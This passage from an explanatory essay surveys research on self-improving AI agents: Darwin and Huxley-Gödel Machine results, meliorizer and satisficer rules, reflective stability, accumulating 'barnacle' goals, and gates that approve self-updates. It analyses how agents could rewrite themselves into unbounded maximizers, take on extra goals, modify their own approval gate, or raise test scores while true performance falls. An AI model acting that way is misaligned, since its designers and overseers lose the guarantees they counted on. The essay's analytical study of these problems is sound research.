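The winning agent's history suggests a reason for the gap. Two of its ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower on SWE-bench than their own parents. A meliorizer that judged each version by its score would have rejected both and lost this path to the best agent. It might have found another path, but the greedy version didn't find one as good in the same number of steps.

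The improvements also depended partly on the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5 percent and the original agent scored 19 percent. With the same model, the Polyglot agent scored 36.8 percent, barely above the original's 35.6 percent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) also points out that a gain at the end of a run doesn't show that any particular edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

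### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's coding score often doesn't match its ability to improve itself.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The value of a clade is the expected performance of the best agent it will eventually contain. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the machine estimates it by pooling the test results of all the clade's members so far and taking the share passed. Suppose that agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two offspring pass 20 and 25. Its clade has passed 75 of 180, or 42 percent. Agent B passes only 24, but its offspring pass 33 and 36, so its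 clade has passed 93 of 180, or 52 percent. A system that compared only the agents' own scores would prefer A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to modify B next. It chooses partly at random, so a clade with few tests still has a chance of being chosen.

Wang and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted the best score that any of an agent's descendants later reached. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's own score had a correlation of only 0.29 (1 would be perfect agreement) with that best score on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the clade estimate in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.63. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's advantage is smaller on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.41) and larger on Polyglot (0.87 against 0.36). The comparison is imperfect because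 each system produced its own set of agents.

Wang and colleagues then gave three systems the same starting agent and 800 task evaluations each. The starting agent solved 40 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent reached 56.7 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine's reached 53.3, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system that always modifies its best version so far, reached 50.0. On Polyglot, the starting agent solved 20.3 percent, and the three systems reached 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 percent. The ranking is the same on both benchmarks, but the gaps are small. On SWE-bench, the top two systems differ by two tasks, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors after 45 percent of its evaluation budget. The difference in computing time is clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and the Darwin Gödel Machine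 used 1,231.

Wang and colleagues also noticed a selection effect somewhat similar to the coin bet. When their system ran many tests at once, the easy tasks tended to finish first, so many new agents had near-perfect records after ten tests. Their scores then dropped quickly, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests. A system that accepted changes based on the early results would have relied on evidence that was accurate but skewed toward easy tasks.

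The idea of a clade fits Schmidhuber's reply to the asteroid problem. The program that saves 1,000 people scores well but has no descendants, so its clade is worth exactly 1,000 lives. The unchanged agent scores 0, but its clade may include a program that saves everyone. Wang and colleagues prove that a machine with access to the true value of every clade could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions to accept or reject rewrites. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance counts, that proofs use none of a fixed budget while each rewrite uses one unit of it, and that the machine can repeat tests without one test affecting another.

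The Huxley-Gödel Machine can estimate the value of a clade because it can let a weak agent produce descendants, see how they do and return to another branch if they fail. An agent facing an asteroid gets only one attempt, so it has to judge the value of its future search without that experience, which was the original difficulty. The results therefore support keeping weaker versions and looking beyond the next step when mistakes do little harm, but they give much less guidance about swaps that an agent can't reverse.

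The scores are already out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that used a different language model and reached 78.3 percent on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 percent on Polyglot. Later designs also use more evidence for each change. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares results across tasks and lines of descent before editing an agent's code, whereas earlier systems often relied on a single failed attempt at one task.

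### The 2013 verdict

Despite the asteroid case, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded meliorizing as a reasonable candidate for agents that can't examine all their options, though they didn't claim it was the right rule.

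## Would a meliorizer choose to remain one?

An agent that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its rule for accepting rewrites. A meliorizer keeps its rule only until it finds a proof that it would do better with a different one.

A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it can approve a successor with the same rule, and reflectively stable if the agent would approve only such successors. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, which can approve another satisficer but can also approve a maximizer that it expects to reach its threshold. An agent can be stable in one respect but not another. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will build successors with the same goal, so its goal is stable even if its way of choosing actions isn't.

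Arbital classes meliorizing as consistent but probably not stable. It treats consistency as demonstrable, though the closest proof, by Fallenstein and Soares, is for a slightly different agent.

Suppose a meliorizer's expected utility is 0.6 if it stays as it is. A successor with the same rule and a better starting plan is worth 0.7, and a maximizing successor is worth 0.8. The agent can approve either one if it can prove the improvement. If it becomes the better meliorizer first, a later successor has to beat 0.7, which the maximizer still does. The rule compares only the expected utilities, so how the successor makes decisions matters only through its effect on them. A satisficer that already had a plan worth 0.7 and a matching threshold would also beat the original 0.6.

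These numbers assume that the agent can build a maximizer worth 0.8. A successor that tried to assess every version of a plan with 60 yes-or-no choices would need more than 36 years at a billion versions a second. In an emergency it would be worth very little, so the meliorizer would reject it. But the agent could feasibly build a successor that picks the best plan from a shortlist of a million, and it may not need to know which plan the successor will pick. If the shortlist contains a plan provably worth 0.65, and the successor scores plans correctly, its choice is worth at least 0.65. An agent that had already adopted that plan would need to know that the list contains a better one. If the successor scores plans by proofs in the agent's own theory, the Löbian obstacle makes it hard for the agent to prove that the scores are correct. These difficulties may delay the switch, but the rule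 doesn't forbid it.

Hibbard (2011) proves in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent already following an optimal policy, as an ideal maximizer does, won't modify itself if modifications must strictly increase value. A meliorizer usually has room for improvement, so this proof doesn't rule out self-modification.

The switch matters because what the designers have established about a meliorizer may not hold for its replacement. Arbital raises this concern about satisficers and adds that an agent with little ability to rewrite itself might still build parts, or outside machines, that don't satisfice. The switch seems to be a smaller loss for a meliorizer's designers, because a satisficer's designers may have counted on it to stop at "enough", while a meliorizer would have kept accepting improvements anyway.

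### Armstrong's satisficers

Stuart Armstrong had made this argument about satisficers in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer sometimes settles for less than the best option, so having a maximizer pursue a goal is worth at least as much as having a satisficer pursue it, unless others penalize maximizers for being maximizers. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer work out the strategy. This may be easier for an agent that is good at rewriting itself.

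A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse in order to get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and so expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. That meets the threshold, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer.

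Other readers objected that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the 9. That avoids the rewrite, but she then acts as a maximizer would. Another proposal was to change her utility function so that paperclips beyond the ninth have no value, which removes her reason to switch. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function.

A meliorizer would do well on this show without changing its rule. If its current plan is to take the 9, it can prove that refusing is better and change plans. In general, though, Armstrong's conclusion seems to apply more strongly to meliorizers. A satisficer has no reason to prefer staying or switching if both reach its threshold, but a Gödel machine will switch if it proves in time that a maximizing successor is better.

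In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong looked for agents that would refuse to become maximizers. One of them wants its expected utility to lie between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, but chance removes one of them before it chooses. A maximizer would average (10 + 10 + 5) / 3, or about 8.3, which is too high, so the agent doesn't become a maximizer. It can choose at random instead and average 5.

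Neither a satisficer nor a meliorizer can reject a successor for being too good, because raising the expected utility of an option that passes never makes it fail.

Armstrong's range doesn't solve the problem either. The agent could satisfy it by carrying out an extreme plan worth 10 half the time and doing nothing the other half. If the three actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, the agent would want to rewrite itself after all. A reply below the essay calls the design "highly unstable".

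### Barnacles

A successor may also keep its parent's goal and add others. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call such additions "barnacles". Suppose that a parent's goal G is to get supplies to the island, and that it will build any successor it can prove achieves G. A successor that delivers the supplies and then builds a lighthouse passes, because the parent doesn't need to prove that it pursues only G. If that successor requires its own successor to do both, and the new one adds a third goal, the extra goals accumulate.

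This argument concerns goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, and extending it to expected utility, as follows, is inference. Building a lighthouse takes time and material, so it will usually lower the successor's value by the parent's utility function. Suppose the current plan is worth 0.6, a successor that doesn't build the lighthouse is worth 0.8, and one that does is worth 0.75. A maximizer offered both successors takes the one worth 0.8, while a meliorizer takes whichever comes first. If the lighthouse builder comes first, that successor may later drop the lighthouse for a gain of 0.05, but only if it still judges proposals by the original utility function. It may refuse if it has come to value lighthouses for their own sake.

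So the rule allows barnacles but limits the loss they cause. These added goals can use up nearly all the gain from a swap, but they can't make the swap worse than the current plan, as long as the parent counts everything the successor and its descendants will do for those goals. A barnacle that causes no loss can come along with any real improvement, and a strict meliorizer will then have no reason to remove it. Such a barnacle could still do harm if the utility function leaves out something people care about.

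Fallenstein and Soares's tiling proof restricts barnacles a little further. It requires the parent to conclude that the successor's actions are at least as good as its fallback by the parent's own utility function. The proof would fail if the successor's target theorem also assigned value to lighthouses. But the successor's suggester could still favor lighthouses among the actions that pass, since the proof doesn't specify how the suggester chooses.

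### The "other-izer" problem

Arbital calls the search for a better rule the "other-izer" problem. The rule should make sense for an agent with limited computing power, and people should be comfortable with its use in a general AI built for limited tasks. It should be at least reflectively consistent and preferably stable. Arbital's desired features also include an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimizes. Meliorizing has no such setting, because the agent accepts proven improvements for as long as it finds them.

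Stability looks hard to reconcile with the rest. An agent that judges successors only by expected utility will approve any successor that provably scores higher, whatever rule that successor uses. The agent's own rule is stable only if it already does as well as any alternative the agent could switch to, or if it also requires the agent to consider how a successor makes decisions. A ban on maximizers would be one way to add such a requirement, but a reply to Armstrong's 2011 essay calls it "very tricky" to write a ban on becoming or releasing "a maximiser or something similar".

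### Tiling research since 2024

Recent tiling research has mostly returned to maximizing, and few people work on it. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists seven posts from 2024 and 2025, four of them by Abram Demski, who left MIRI in 2024 and looked for collaborators. Demski treats tiling as a test of decision rules. If a rule recommends switching to another rule, something is wrong with it, so a meliorizer that would become a maximizer fails the test.

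Demski has also lost interest in agents that act on proofs and prefers agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such agents. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport used the probabilistic approach in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), which *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 follow-up, calls DHR25.

Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what it would observe. One version of the theory chooses the responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. It is easy to prove that this version gains nothing from rewriting itself, but the proof reveals little about trust, because one calculation settles everything. The main theorem concerns a version that chooses one response at a time, without knowing exactly what it will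 do elsewhere. It makes five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be another rewrite.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a rewrite is worth the same as an action that looks identical from outside, combined with already having the response that the rewrite would force.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: if the agent knows only that its other response will come from the best pair of responses, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair would bring.
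- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the other response it would choose on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it chooses by its rule, though it needn't know which action results.

The theorem is that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Writing E(u | a) for the utility the agent expects if it takes action a,

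E(u | rewrite) ≤ the highest E(u | a) among actions that don't rewrite the agent.

A rewrite in effect chooses two responses at once, so it can't be worth more than the best pair. The agent already expects to choose its other response from the best pair, so it has nothing to gain by rewriting itself to force that choice.

In the paper's example of an agent without coordination, the agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red the other time, its expected payoff is $4 for red and only $2 for green, so it presses red. It would then gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. Action Coordination excludes such cases.

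Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call their results sketches and consider the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The assumption also takes for granted much of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff couldn't see how to prove for a maximizer in 2013.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the assumption by allowing an error ε. The agent then values rewriting itself at most ε more than staying as it is, and under further conditions the average error over many rounds shrinks to zero as the agent learns. This guarantee covers only some situations unless we also assume something about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, or the agent commits to keep trying every combination of actions.

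An average error that approaches zero is a weak guarantee for rewrites that an agent can't undo. Suppose the error is 1 on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise. After 10,000 rounds the average is 0.01, but the agent has made 100 mistakes and will keep making them. Both papers also restrict rewrites to a single response, so they don't yet cover an agent that replaces its whole decision rule. In Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the next step is to let instances of the agent communicate, though Demski's first proof sketch turned out to be wrong.

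None of this research addresses meliorizing. The 2025 proof wouldn't apply directly, because it relies on the agent expecting its later choices to be the best ones, while a meliorizer expects them only to be improvements. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but a logic doesn't determine which decision rule an agent should use.

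The closest recent work to the meliorizer's rule concerns "gates", procedures that accept or reject each proposed update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Nor can a gate that decides partly at random be right at least two thirds of the time on every update. Missing some improvements is therefore a fault that a meliorizer shares with every reliable gate. When a gate uses limited tests, a series of accepted updates can also raise the test score every time while true performance falls.

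These results take the gate as given. Amin (2026) classifies such systems partly by whether they can modify their own gate. A meliorizer can, and its current gate will allow the change if the agent finds a proof that the new gate is better.
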